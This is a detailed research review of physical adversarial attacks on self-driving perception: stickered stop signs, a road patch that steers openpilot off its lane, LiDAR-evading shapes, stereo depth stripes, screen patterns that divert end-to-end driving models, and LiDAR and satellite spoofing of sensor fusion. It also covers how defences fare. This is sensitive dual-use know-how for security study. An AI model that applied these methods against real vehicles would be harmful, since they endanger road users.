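Early adversarial images often stopped working after a small change in viewpoint or lighting. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including such changes in the search for the pattern. They called the method *expectation over transformation*. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises:

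E[ *J*( *f*( *t*(*x* + δ) ), *y*′ ) ] + λ‖δ‖, with *t* drawn at random from *T*

The symbols mean:

- *x* is the object's normal appearance, and δ is the change to it.
- *T* is the range of viewing conditions, and *t* is one of them, such as a view from 20 metres at dusk.
- *f* is the perception model, and *y*′ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants.
- *J* is the loss, which is small when the model is confident of *y*′.
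- E is the average over the viewing conditions.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ sets how much a conspicuous change counts against the pattern.

Suppose one pattern makes a model 99% confident of the wrong answer from straight ahead but only 5% confident from the side, while a second pattern makes it 70% and 60% confident. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence, the first pattern's average loss is 1.5 and the second's is 0.43, so the method selects the second. In practice, a program renders the object under a batch of random conditions, calculates how each part of the pattern affects the average loss, adjusts the pattern to reduce that loss, and repeats.

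Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed in this way. In 100 photos from different viewpoints, an image classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. They found that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. A pattern for use on a road therefore tends to be visible to people, so attackers try to make it look innocent rather than hide it.

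Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, added two limits for road signs. A mask *M* confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker cannot repaint the background, and its shape can resemble graffiti. A printability score, *NPS*, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the differences from all the printable colours, so a printable colour scores zero. The quantity to minimise becomes:

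λ‖*M*·δ‖ + *NPS* + E[ *J*( *f*( *xi* + *Ti*(*M*·δ) ), *y*′ ) ]

Here *xi* is one of many pictures of the sign, and *Ti* turns and scales the pattern to match that picture. Some of the pictures are real photos taken under different conditions, because simulated changes can miss physical effects.

### The stop-sign dispute

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. This worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in their stationary tests. In video filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

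The classifier's task was easier than that of a car's vision system, though. The researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a car must first find the sign in the whole scene. The classifier also only had to choose among 17 kinds of sign.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photos and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping an image closely around the sign removes most of the effect of distance and angle, because the sign always fills the picture. A detector draws its own, less exact box around the sign, so a pattern has to work in many positions within that box. An earlier paper, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), had also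 found that printed patterns lost their effect as the camera moved away. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues replied within months in a short *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), and followed it with a full paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). The version of YOLO they attacked proposes 1,805 boxes per image and could detect the sign in any of them, so they set the loss to the highest stop-sign score in any box. They also varied the sign's size and position in the scene during the search. The table shows how often the detectors missed the sign.

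| Attack | Detector | Laboratory video | Outdoor video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster designed against YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

This settled the argument about detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles as an open question and tested at distances up to 30 feet (9 metres). A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake to a stop, so it has to detect the sign from farther away than that. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) addressed the range problem by combining two patterns in one design, one for long distances and one for short.

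*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises the more basic objection that a self-driving car must cope with a missing stop sign anyway, because detectors miss some ordinary signs and some junctions have lost theirs. An attacker could get much the same result by taking the sign down.

### Does the car drive through?

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether these signs would make a whole vehicle fail to stop. They tested three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, in five attack-detector pairings. They printed full-size signs, filmed them on a road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, randomly deleting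 detections to match the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and speed control from openpilot.

The attacks hid the sign about 45% of the time on average, yet the car never crossed the stop line. They were weakest at the distances that mattered for braking. In one case, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car travelling at 30 mph had to start braking, so the system was already tracking the sign.

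The averages also overstate how well the attacks work. Eykholt and colleagues' pattern scored 71.2% against YOLO v2, but that detector never found the unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. An unaltered stop sign would score 66% when calculated in the same way from Wang and colleagues' detection rates.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. First, they corrected the mix of sign sizes used in the search. Earlier attacks treated all sizes as equally common, but as a car approaches a sign, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. At constant speed, it doubles in size between 40 and 20 metres, then doubles again between 20 and 10 metres in half the time. The share of frames in which the sign is *s* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*s*².

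Second, they concentrated on the distances that decide the outcome, from the farthest point where the detector can find an ordinary sign to the point where the car can no longer stop. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line, with ten runs per entry.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
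| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (after a further adjustment) |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70% with both changes, but only to 20% with the corrected sizes alone and 28% with the chosen distances alone. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car must detect the sign from farther away, where it appears smaller and is easier to hide.

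The original attacks' zero success rates depend partly on the simulation set-up. The simulator deleted detections independently in each frame, whereas real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, which makes them harder for a tracker to bridge. The simulated car could also brake hard, at 6 m/s², and stop from 35 mph in 20 metres. At 3.4 m/s², it needs 36 metres. With this gentler braking, one of the original attacks succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with Autoware's.

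The result also does not extend to every object. A printed T-shirt from earlier research, designed to hide the person wearing it, led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%. Wang and colleagues' work is strong evidence against judging an attack by its average success per frame, but weaker evidence that the older attacks were harmless.

### A dirty patch on the road

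Lane centring is a more direct target than stop-sign recognition because an error in the detected lane feeds straight into the steering. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a patch that looks like a dirty road repair and makes openpilot detect a lane that bends to one side. The patch was 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long in the main tests. It is grey, with marks darker than the lane lines, and the real lines stay visible on top of it, so a human driver still sees the original lane.

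Openpilot limits how fast the steering can turn, so even if the patch makes the software command a sharp turn in one frame, the steering angle changes by at most 1.25 degrees before the next. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to work on many frames in a row, but the camera's view in each frame depends on how the car steered in the earlier ones. Once the car has turned slightly, a pattern designed for the original view may no longer work.

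Sato and colleagues therefore optimised the patch over a whole simulated drive:

1. They convert a recorded camera frame to a view from above and insert the patch.
2. Openpilot's software detects the lane in the altered frame and chooses a steering angle.
3. A simple model of the car's motion calculates where that steering would take it.
4. They shift and rotate the next recorded frame to show the road from the new position, and repeat the process.

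The program then adjusts the patch to bend the predicted path as far as possible across all the frames.

An attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for a driver's reaction time. This requires a sideways movement of 0.735 metres on a motorway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. In 80 scenarios built from 40 recorded clips, the patch succeeded 97.5 to 100% of the time, depending on how faint the dirt was. The successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, so a driver who started to react at the first sign of trouble would be 1.6 seconds too late.

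Comparing the patch with two simpler attacks shows how much the linked frames matter. One attack applied expectation over transformation to a single frame, and the other painted false white lane lines over the same area.

| Length of the patch | Linked frames | Single frame | False lane lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

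Those results come from recorded drives with the patch added digitally. Sato and colleagues tested the physical steps separately. They printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and filmed them with openpilot's camera. The software's steering output was 24.5 degrees left, close to the intended 23.4, and it was still 20 to 24 degrees under 12 lighting conditions. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run from 18 starting positions, although the patch there was 70 metres long.

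In the final test, a Toyota Camry running openpilot drove at 28 mph toward cardboard boxes just outside its lane. It hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never activated. The brake might have responded differently to a real vehicle than to cardboard.

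In that test, the researchers fed the false lane data directly into the software instead of placing a patch on the road, partly because they had no private test track. There is evidence for each step of the attack, but no single experiment went from a printed patch to a real car leaving its lane. The researchers also designed the patch with full knowledge of a 2019 version of openpilot. Patches made for one of three versions of its lane model worked on the other two 63% of the time on average.

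A driver could also notice the patch itself and take over early. In a study with 100 participants, fewer than a quarter decided to take over before the most visible version took effect. People who are already using lane centring may be paying less attention than study participants do.

### Shapes that a LiDAR detector misses

Printed colours have little effect on a LiDAR's distance measurements, so an attacker has to change an object's shape instead. The attacker cannot move the measured points freely, because each one must lie where a laser beam meets the surface.

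Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for object shapes that deceive the LiDAR detection in Baidu's Apollo. They built a simulated LiDAR that calculates how moving a small piece of an object's surface changes the point cloud. Apollo sorts these points into a grid and counts how many fall into each cell. Moving a point slightly usually leaves the counts unchanged, so the search gets no information about whether the move helped. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with a smooth approximation in which a point belongs partly to several neighbouring cells, which let the search follow gradual improvements. A second term in the loss kept the object smooth and close to its original shape.

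Researchers searched for object shapes that would mislead the Apollo driving system, 3D-printed the results and drove a car with a LiDAR past them. They report that the printed object consistently misled the system, although Apollo detects an ordinary box of similar size. This is a component-level result, and the search used single frames and left out the tracker.

Later work moved from hiding small objects to hiding cars and people, which matters more. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) presents an object that hides a vehicle from LiDAR detectors. According to *Navigating Threats*, the object sits on the vehicle's roof. *OBJVanish* (2025) uses a text-to-3D model to search for combinations of a person, a pose and objects that detectors miss. People can recreate these scenes with real objects, without 3D printing. Combinations of several objects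 had the greatest effect, which suggests that a pedestrian carrying awkward things might go undetected even without an attacker.

### Stripes that shift stereo depth

Stereo cameras can misjudge distance because of a pattern that nobody has optimised at all. Such a camera takes two pictures side by side, and a close object shifts more between them than a distant one. The shift, or *disparity*, gives the depth:

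depth = focal length × distance between the cameras / disparity

To find the disparity, the software takes a small area around position *x* in the left picture and looks along the same row of the right picture for the best match. If *C*(*x*, *d*) measures how badly the two areas match at disparity *d*, the software chooses the *d* with the lowest *C*. With a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains, many candidates match almost equally well:

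*C*(*x*, *d*) ≈ *C*(*x*, *d* + *ns*), for any whole number *n*

Suppose the focal length in pixels times the distance between the cameras in metres is 120. A car 10 metres away then has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, disparities of 8 and 16 pixels match about as well as 12. A disparity of 8 pixels corresponds to a depth of 15 metres, and 16 pixels to 7.5 metres.

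Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that an attacker can control the depth the software reports. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. These steps can affect which of several similar matches the software picks. With simple repeating patterns, they made a ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, perceive obstacles as up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. They found similar weaknesses in a second camera, two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks for estimating depth.

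*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of it seem closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework, and in CARLA simulations the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. Such braking mainly endangers whoever is driving behind. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be worse, since the car might brake too late, but the braking test did not cover this.

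The result is surprising because *DepthVanish* had reported a year earlier that a plain repeated pattern hardly worked. A patch 7 metres away appeared to be 7.1 metres away. The paper then optimised the spacing between parts of the pattern. The outcome may depend on how well the repetition suits the camera and on the matching software.

Other recent attacks on stereo vision also use optimisation. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers an object with camouflage that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly between stereo models. An attack that exploits an ambiguity common to all stereo matching might transfer better. Such an ambiguity can also cause errors without an attacker, for example when the cameras view a fence or a row of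 evenly spaced objects.

### Steering an end-to-end model to another destination

The attacks so far aim to cause a single error, such as a missed sign or a sudden brake. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) try to divert a car and its passengers to a different place while the car continues to drive normally. They attack two end-to-end driving models, SimLingo and TCP. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that combines camera images with a language model to produce a path for the car. TCP is a smaller neural network that also produces a path from images.

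The attacker's car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a screen on its back. Before the attack, a program prepares patterns for five steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. Sun and colleagues use a second optimisation to change the background and the victim car's other inputs so that each pattern fails, then improve the pattern against those conditions. Expectation over transformation would instead optimise each pattern for average conditions.

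A rear camera measures the victim's position and heading. If the victim starts to turn left when the attacker wants it to go straight, the screen switches to a pattern that pulls it right. With this feedback, no single pattern has to work perfectly. At red lights and stop signs, the screen goes blank so that the victim stops as usual.

In CARLA, an attack succeeded if the victim ended up within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination:

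| Junctions on the route | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Total | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

The hijacked car drove about as smoothly as a car following the same route on purpose. At two of five stop signs, however, it did not stop again after the attacker's car had moved off. On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the failures, and low sun reflected off it in the third.

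It is less clear how much of this was due to the patterns. A driving model may tend to follow the vehicle in front, and Sun and colleagues do not report a test in which the lead car drove the same routes with a blank screen. After the pattern changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73% of the time for SimLingo and 78% for TCP, compared with about half expected by chance.

An indoor test with small model cars isolates the patterns' effect better. The victim car had instructions to drive straight, and without a pattern it steered within about 1.5 degrees of straight. A "left" pattern on a phone screen turned it 20.5 degrees left on average, and a "right" pattern turned it 13.1 degrees right. So the patterns can steer TCP in the physical world, but diverting a car to another destination was tested only in simulation. Both targets are research driving models that rely mainly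 on one front camera.

### Filters, robust training and attackers who adapt

The simplest defence is to clean up each image before the model uses it. Sato and colleagues tried five such filters against the road patch, including JPEG compression, added noise and blurring. Strong settings weakened the attack, but they also made the car leave its lane on normal roads. With settings mild enough for normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

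Sun and colleagues tested a filter that finds and smooths areas with unusually sharp contrasts, which adversarial patterns often have. It added about 11 milliseconds per frame and cut successful hijackings of TCP from 13 of 14 routes to 9. Most of that improvement made little practical difference. In four of the five failed hijackings, the car followed 98 to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off, so it would still have taken its passengers to the wrong area.

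Neither group had to redesign its patterns to get past these filters. An *adaptive attack*, which takes the defence into account, should do better still. Expectation over transformation makes such an attack fairly easy, because an attacker who knows the filter can include it in *T* and search for a pattern that works after filtering. Adding randomness to the filter helps less than one might hope, because the method already averages over random changes. Testing a filter only against patterns designed without it is therefore weak evidence that the filter works.

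Robust training, also known as adversarial training, trains a model on deceptive examples labelled with the correct answers. Wang and colleagues mention it as a possible defence against hidden objects. It protects best against the kinds of change that appeared in training, so a model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel may still fail on a large, visible patch. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* questions whether robustness to tiny changes is worth having if the model then misses more of the ordinary stop signs, which are far more common than altered ones.

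Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not work for stereo depth. Their own defence targets the ambiguity between competing matches, using the matches' similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths. An attacker could make the stripes less regular so that the matches no longer look alike, but that would also reduce the ambiguity on which the attack depends. This defence may therefore be harder to adapt to than a filter that only looks for suspicious patterns.

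## Attacks on systems that combine several sensors

A printed pattern hardly changes what a LiDAR measures, and a laser aimed at a LiDAR need not affect a camera. A car with both sensors could therefore compare their readings and ignore the sensor under attack. Researchers have seldom tested whether this works. Only 7 of the 48 papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed cover attacks on systems that combine sensors. The existing experiments suggest that sensor fusion protects well against crude attacks but poorly against carefully designed ones.

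### Combining data late or early

In *late fusion*, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches the finished detections. It projects the LiDAR's 3D box onto the camera image and compares it with the camera's box, using a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

If the intersection over union (IoU) of two detections is above a chosen threshold, the software treats them as one object. Apollo and Autoware match detections with hand-written rules. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers can debug such rules more easily than a neural network.

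In the example of the lorry 45 metres ahead, an attacker injects a false car into the LiDAR data in an empty part of the next lane. The camera has found nothing in the part of the image where the false car's box lands, so the IoU is 0. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so a rule that requires a match drops the false car.

Now suppose the false points lie directly behind the lorry and make the LiDAR detector report it at 52 metres instead of 45. An object's width and height in an image shrink in proportion to its distance, so the LiDAR's box is 45/52 as wide and as tall as the camera's and lies inside it:

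IoU = (45/52)² ≈ 0.75

The software accepts the match and may take the distance from the LiDAR, because a single camera measures distance poorly. The boxes would still match if the LiDAR placed the lorry anywhere from about 32 to 64 metres away. The rule checks an object's direction and apparent size, but checks its distance only very loosely.

*Early fusion* combines the sensors' data before any objects are detected. The software matches each LiDAR point to a pixel and attaches information from the image to that point. One neural network then detects objects in the combined data. Many newer models instead combine *features*, the intermediate values that a network computes from each sensor's data. In these designs, the network learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, without an explicit overlap rule.

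Late fusion also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor detects. If both sensors must agree, an attacker has to deceive both to create a phantom object but only one to hide a real object. If one sensor's detection is enough, the reverse is true. With two sensors, any fixed rule therefore allows at least one of these attacks to succeed by deceiving a single sensor.

### Does a second sensor stop LiDAR spoofing?

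Cao and colleagues challenge the usual argument for fusion, which is that as long as an attacker leaves one sensor alone, some possible fusion algorithm could rely on that sensor and detect the attack. But the algorithm has to identify which sensor is reliable, and FusED's idealised method could do this only by using the simulator.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) used recorded drives to test whether fusion protects against attacks. They first added up to 200 false LiDAR points without regard to the camera image. Three of four fusion detectors generally reported the false object less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, reported it more often, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack. Fusion therefore gives real protection against a false LiDAR object that is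 inconsistent with the camera image.

They then moved the false points into line with a real car. The box drawn around a car in the camera image is consistent with anything inside a widening pyramid, or *frustum*, that starts at the camera and extends through the car. False points inside this frustum therefore appear to match the camera's detection, whether they are in front of the car or behind it.

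In one example, the target car was 25 metres away and returned 238 real points. Twenty false points scattered 7 metres behind it made the detector report the car at the false position. The detector uses the camera to find a car, then searches the matching part of the point cloud for a single object, so it reported the false car instead of the real one.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on seven detectors, four of which used fusion. The attack could create a phantom near almost every target car 15 to 40 metres away. At 35 metres, it could hide about half the cars from every detector except EPNET. These figures overstate the success of an attacker who must choose one combination of distance and number of points in advance, because a car counted as vulnerable if *any* tested combination worked. However, the attacker needs no knowledge of the car's software,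 only the target's approximate position.

In a physical test, the researchers used a laser to move a cluster of false points back and forth behind a car. The laser and the victim's LiDAR both stood still. They tested the effects on tracking and driving digitally:

- Ten injections over two seconds produced eight false detections that a tracker accepted. The tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second.
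- Five injections over one second made a vehicle ahead on a motorway appear to accelerate away, which would make adaptive cruise control speed up.
- Apollo braked to a stop for a phantom between it and the car ahead. The researchers altered recorded simulator data, ran Apollo on it offline and replayed its commands, so this was not a full closed-loop test.

### One object that both sensors miss

Cao and colleagues took the more direct approach of deceiving both sensors at once. They changed an object's shape, which affects both its outline in an image and the positions of its LiDAR points. Starting with a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car, they moved small parts of its surface until the camera and LiDAR detectors' confidence scores for it both fell. The search for these changes used expectation over transformation and required full knowledge of both detectors.

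An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, in which case no late-fusion rule can recover it. When the objects were rendered into 100 recorded scenes, the attack succeeded 91 to 100% of the time, depending on the object and the detectors. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the success came from the search and not simply from the cone looking damaged.

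In the first of two physical tests, Apollo missed a full-size printed cube in 107 of 108 LiDAR frames from a real vehicle, but detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. This test used only LiDAR and an older Apollo model. The researchers then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested both sensors on a miniature road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while at least one detected an ordinary cone at 19. At full scale, those positions would be only 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car at normal speed to stop.

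In a closed-loop simulation at 30 km/h, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Nobody tested the attack on a complete self-driving car on a road. Hitting a light plastic cone would do little damage, so the attack is dangerous only if the object is heavy or stands in front of a hazard.

Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success to 66% without affecting detection of ordinary cones. Retraining one camera detector on altered benches cut it to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not redesign the objects to get past either defence, so both figures probably overstate how well the defences work.

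### Deceiving fusion through the camera alone

An attacker may not need to tamper with the LiDAR. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) designed printed patches against six early-fusion models, with full knowledge of each model. The LiDAR data stayed correct, but the patches corrupted the image features and, through them, the combined features.

The attack used a patch either on an object, meant to hide that object, or on the road, meant to hide everything nearby. The table gives the model's confidence in the target object for the first placement and a standard accuracy score for the second, before and after the attack.

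| Model | Confidence, patch on object | Accuracy, patch on road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.66 → 0.11 | 0.81 → 0.81 |
| UVTR | 0.89 → 0.19 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.73 → 0.18 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.89 → 0.55 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.71 → 0.17 | 0.82 → 0.35 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.96 → 0.10 | 0.52 → 0.51 |

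Confidence in the target fell by 79% on average in the fusion models and by 90% in the camera-only model. Correct LiDAR data therefore helped, but much less than one would expect from the argument for fusion. The way a model combines its sensors can matter as much as the number of sensors. The road patch harmed only the two BEVFusion models, which were sensitive to changes anywhere in the image. The other four models were sensitive mainly around the objects.

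For their physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed people crossing a road with and without a printed patch, then digitally inserted the photos into 30 recorded frames without changing the LiDAR data. The patch lowered average detection confidence for the pedestrians from 0.67 to 0.22. This is a component-level result, and the study did not measure whether a tracker would have kept following the pedestrians or whether a car would have stopped.

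### Two false signals that agree

In two recent simulations, an attack creates a phantom object in the camera and LiDAR data at once. The attacker would project an infrared pattern that the camera mistakes for a pedestrian or car, and inject matching points into the LiDAR data.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) imitated the result of such an attack in 400 recorded scenes. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian or car into each image and added matching LiDAR points 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%) with the right label, in the right place and with confidence above 0.5. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

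Khan and Hasan carried out every step digitally, without a projector or laser, and a pasted photo of a real pedestrian is probably much more convincing than infrared light on tarmac. The detector, PointPillars, is a more basic problem. Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a LiDAR-only model, while Khan and Hasan describe their version as part of an early-fusion system. Khan and Hasan report no test with only the false image or only the false points, so the 85.5% could come almost entirely from the LiDAR points and is weak evidence about the value of agreement between sensors.

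Khan and colleagues include a similar simulation in their survey. In the one scene they show, the detector gave the phantom pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43. They report no success rate. They also used PointPillars and made all the changes digitally. They list what the simulation leaves out, including sunlight, infrared filters on cameras, overloaded pixels and the timing of LiDAR pulses.

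Coordinating the two false signals would be difficult in practice. They have to reach the car within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, according to Khan and colleagues. A car at 60 km/h travels 0.8 metres in 50 milliseconds. The attacker also has to estimate where the camera sits relative to the LiDAR and keep adjusting the projection as the car moves. Cao and colleagues chose a single object partly to avoid these problems, since its shape deceives both sensors without synchronisation.

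### When false satellite signals take over

Fusion also helps a car work out its own position. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, studied Apollo's localisation software, which combines satellite positioning, inertial measurements and the matching of LiDAR scans to a map. In one dimension, its Kalman filter corrects a predicted position like this:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new position = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

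*P* is the filter's uncertainty about its prediction, and *R* is the uncertainty of the measurement. The filter also rejects a measurement as an outlier if

(measurement − prediction)² / (*P* + *R*) > 3.84

Suppose *R* is 0.04 m² for the satellite position. When the filter's uncertainty is low, with *P* = 0.01 m², it rejects any satellite position more than 0.44 metres from its prediction and gives those it accepts a weight of 0.2. A single false reading can then move its estimate by at most 0.09 metres. If *P* rises to 0.16 m², the filter accepts shifts of up to 0.88 metres and gives them a weight of 0.8, so a single false reading can move the estimate by up to 0.70 metres.

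LiDAR normally corrects the error from false satellite signals, because Apollo received five LiDAR positions for every satellite position. Shen and colleagues searched for the most harmful false signals in each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive. In 76% of these stretches, even the best attack could not shift the estimated position by the 0.9 metres needed to put a car off a local road. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres.

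In 14% of the stretches, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. The filter and the LiDAR matching were both unusually uncertain at those times, so the filter gave more weight to the false satellite positions. Eventually the estimate was so far off that the correct LiDAR positions failed the outlier test, and the filter rejected them. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over. The car then steers to correct an error that does not exist. For example, if the estimate places it a metre too far right, it moves a metre left.

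In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a period and then rapidly increases the false shift. On six recorded drives, the attack pushed the estimate far enough within two minutes to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in at least 91%. Those rates are for the best attack settings for each drive, chosen with hindsight. With settings chosen in advance, the average rates were 84% and 81%. Shen and colleagues changed the satellite data in recordings and did not transmit false signals to a moving car. A real attacker would also have to follow the victim and track its position closely.

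### How well consistency checks work

Apollo's outlier test checks whether the sensors agree, but the take-over made it reject data from the sensor that was right. Checks on detected objects also have trouble with false points placed in line with a real car.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested three defences that check the LiDAR data alone for physical contradictions. One of them, CARLO, rejects an object if too many laser beams seem to pass through it. It accepts a phantom behind a real car because the car blocks most of the beams. CARLO missed between 92% and 100% of the frustum attacks, depending on the detector. SVF, which adds a front view of the scene to the detector's input, missed 90%.

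ShadowCatcher examines the empty space behind an object. On the four fusion detectors, it missed 58 to 91% of the attacks and wrongly rejected 64 to 97% of real objects, which would make it unusable. The researchers rebuilt these defences because no code was available, so the original versions might do somewhat better.

CARLO also gave attackers a new way to hide a car. False points placed behind a real vehicle make beams appear to have passed through it, so CARLO rejects the vehicle. In simulation, the attack hid roughly 40% of vehicles 50 metres away.

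A defence called LIFE compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Its designers reported that it detects ordinary LiDAR spoofing well but can miss false points behind or very near real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test their attack against LIFE, but they argue that LIFE would miss it too, because it compares the two sensors mainly in the flat camera view, where a phantom in the frustum looks correct.

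A better check would compare a property that the attacker has not matched. For a phantom in line with a real car, that property is distance, which radar or a pair of cameras can measure. For a false position, it might be movement, as in Nagata and colleagues' inertial check. A third sensor also allows a majority vote.

Using more sensors makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. According to Khan and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2024 that specially designed objects could interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. If a car slows down whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can slow it by deceiving just one of them.

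## Tests on production cars and the record from public roads

Most of the attacks on sensor fusion were tested on research models, open-source software or recorded drives. A production car is harder to study because its maker keeps the software secret and changes it through updates. Researchers can usually only put something deceptive in front of the car and watch how the dashboard, steering or brakes respond. Each result applies to one car model and one software version, and several of the best-known tests used products that are now old.

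### Jamming a Tesla in 2016

*Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Xu and Liu, 2016) reports attacks on a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The researchers also tested the parking sensors of Audi, Volkswagen and Ford cars.

Parking sensors send out pulses of ultrasound and time the echoes. The researchers drowned out the echoes with continuous ultrasound. Some of the eight stand-alone sensors they tested registered the noise as an obstacle at zero distance. The others raised their detection threshold to suppress the noise, lost the real echo as well, and reported that nothing was there. The cars behaved like the second group, so an obstacle they had been detecting vanished from the display and no alarm sounded. For a car that parks itself, detecting a false obstacle is much safer than missing a real one, because it makes the car stop.

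The Tesla's display stopped showing the obstacle when the jammer was up to 10 metres away. The car also hit obstacles while parking itself or driving out to its owner, but only when the jammer was within a metre.

For the radar test, the car stood still, 2 to 3 metres from a cart of laboratory equipment that the dashboard showed as another car. When the researchers turned on their transmitter, the icon disappeared. They could produce false distances only by trial and error. According to an article carried by MacSurfer, Xu said that the equipment cost about three times as much as the car, which started at $70,000. The researchers tested the camera on a bench, where a laser aimed straight at the lens blinded it for about three seconds.

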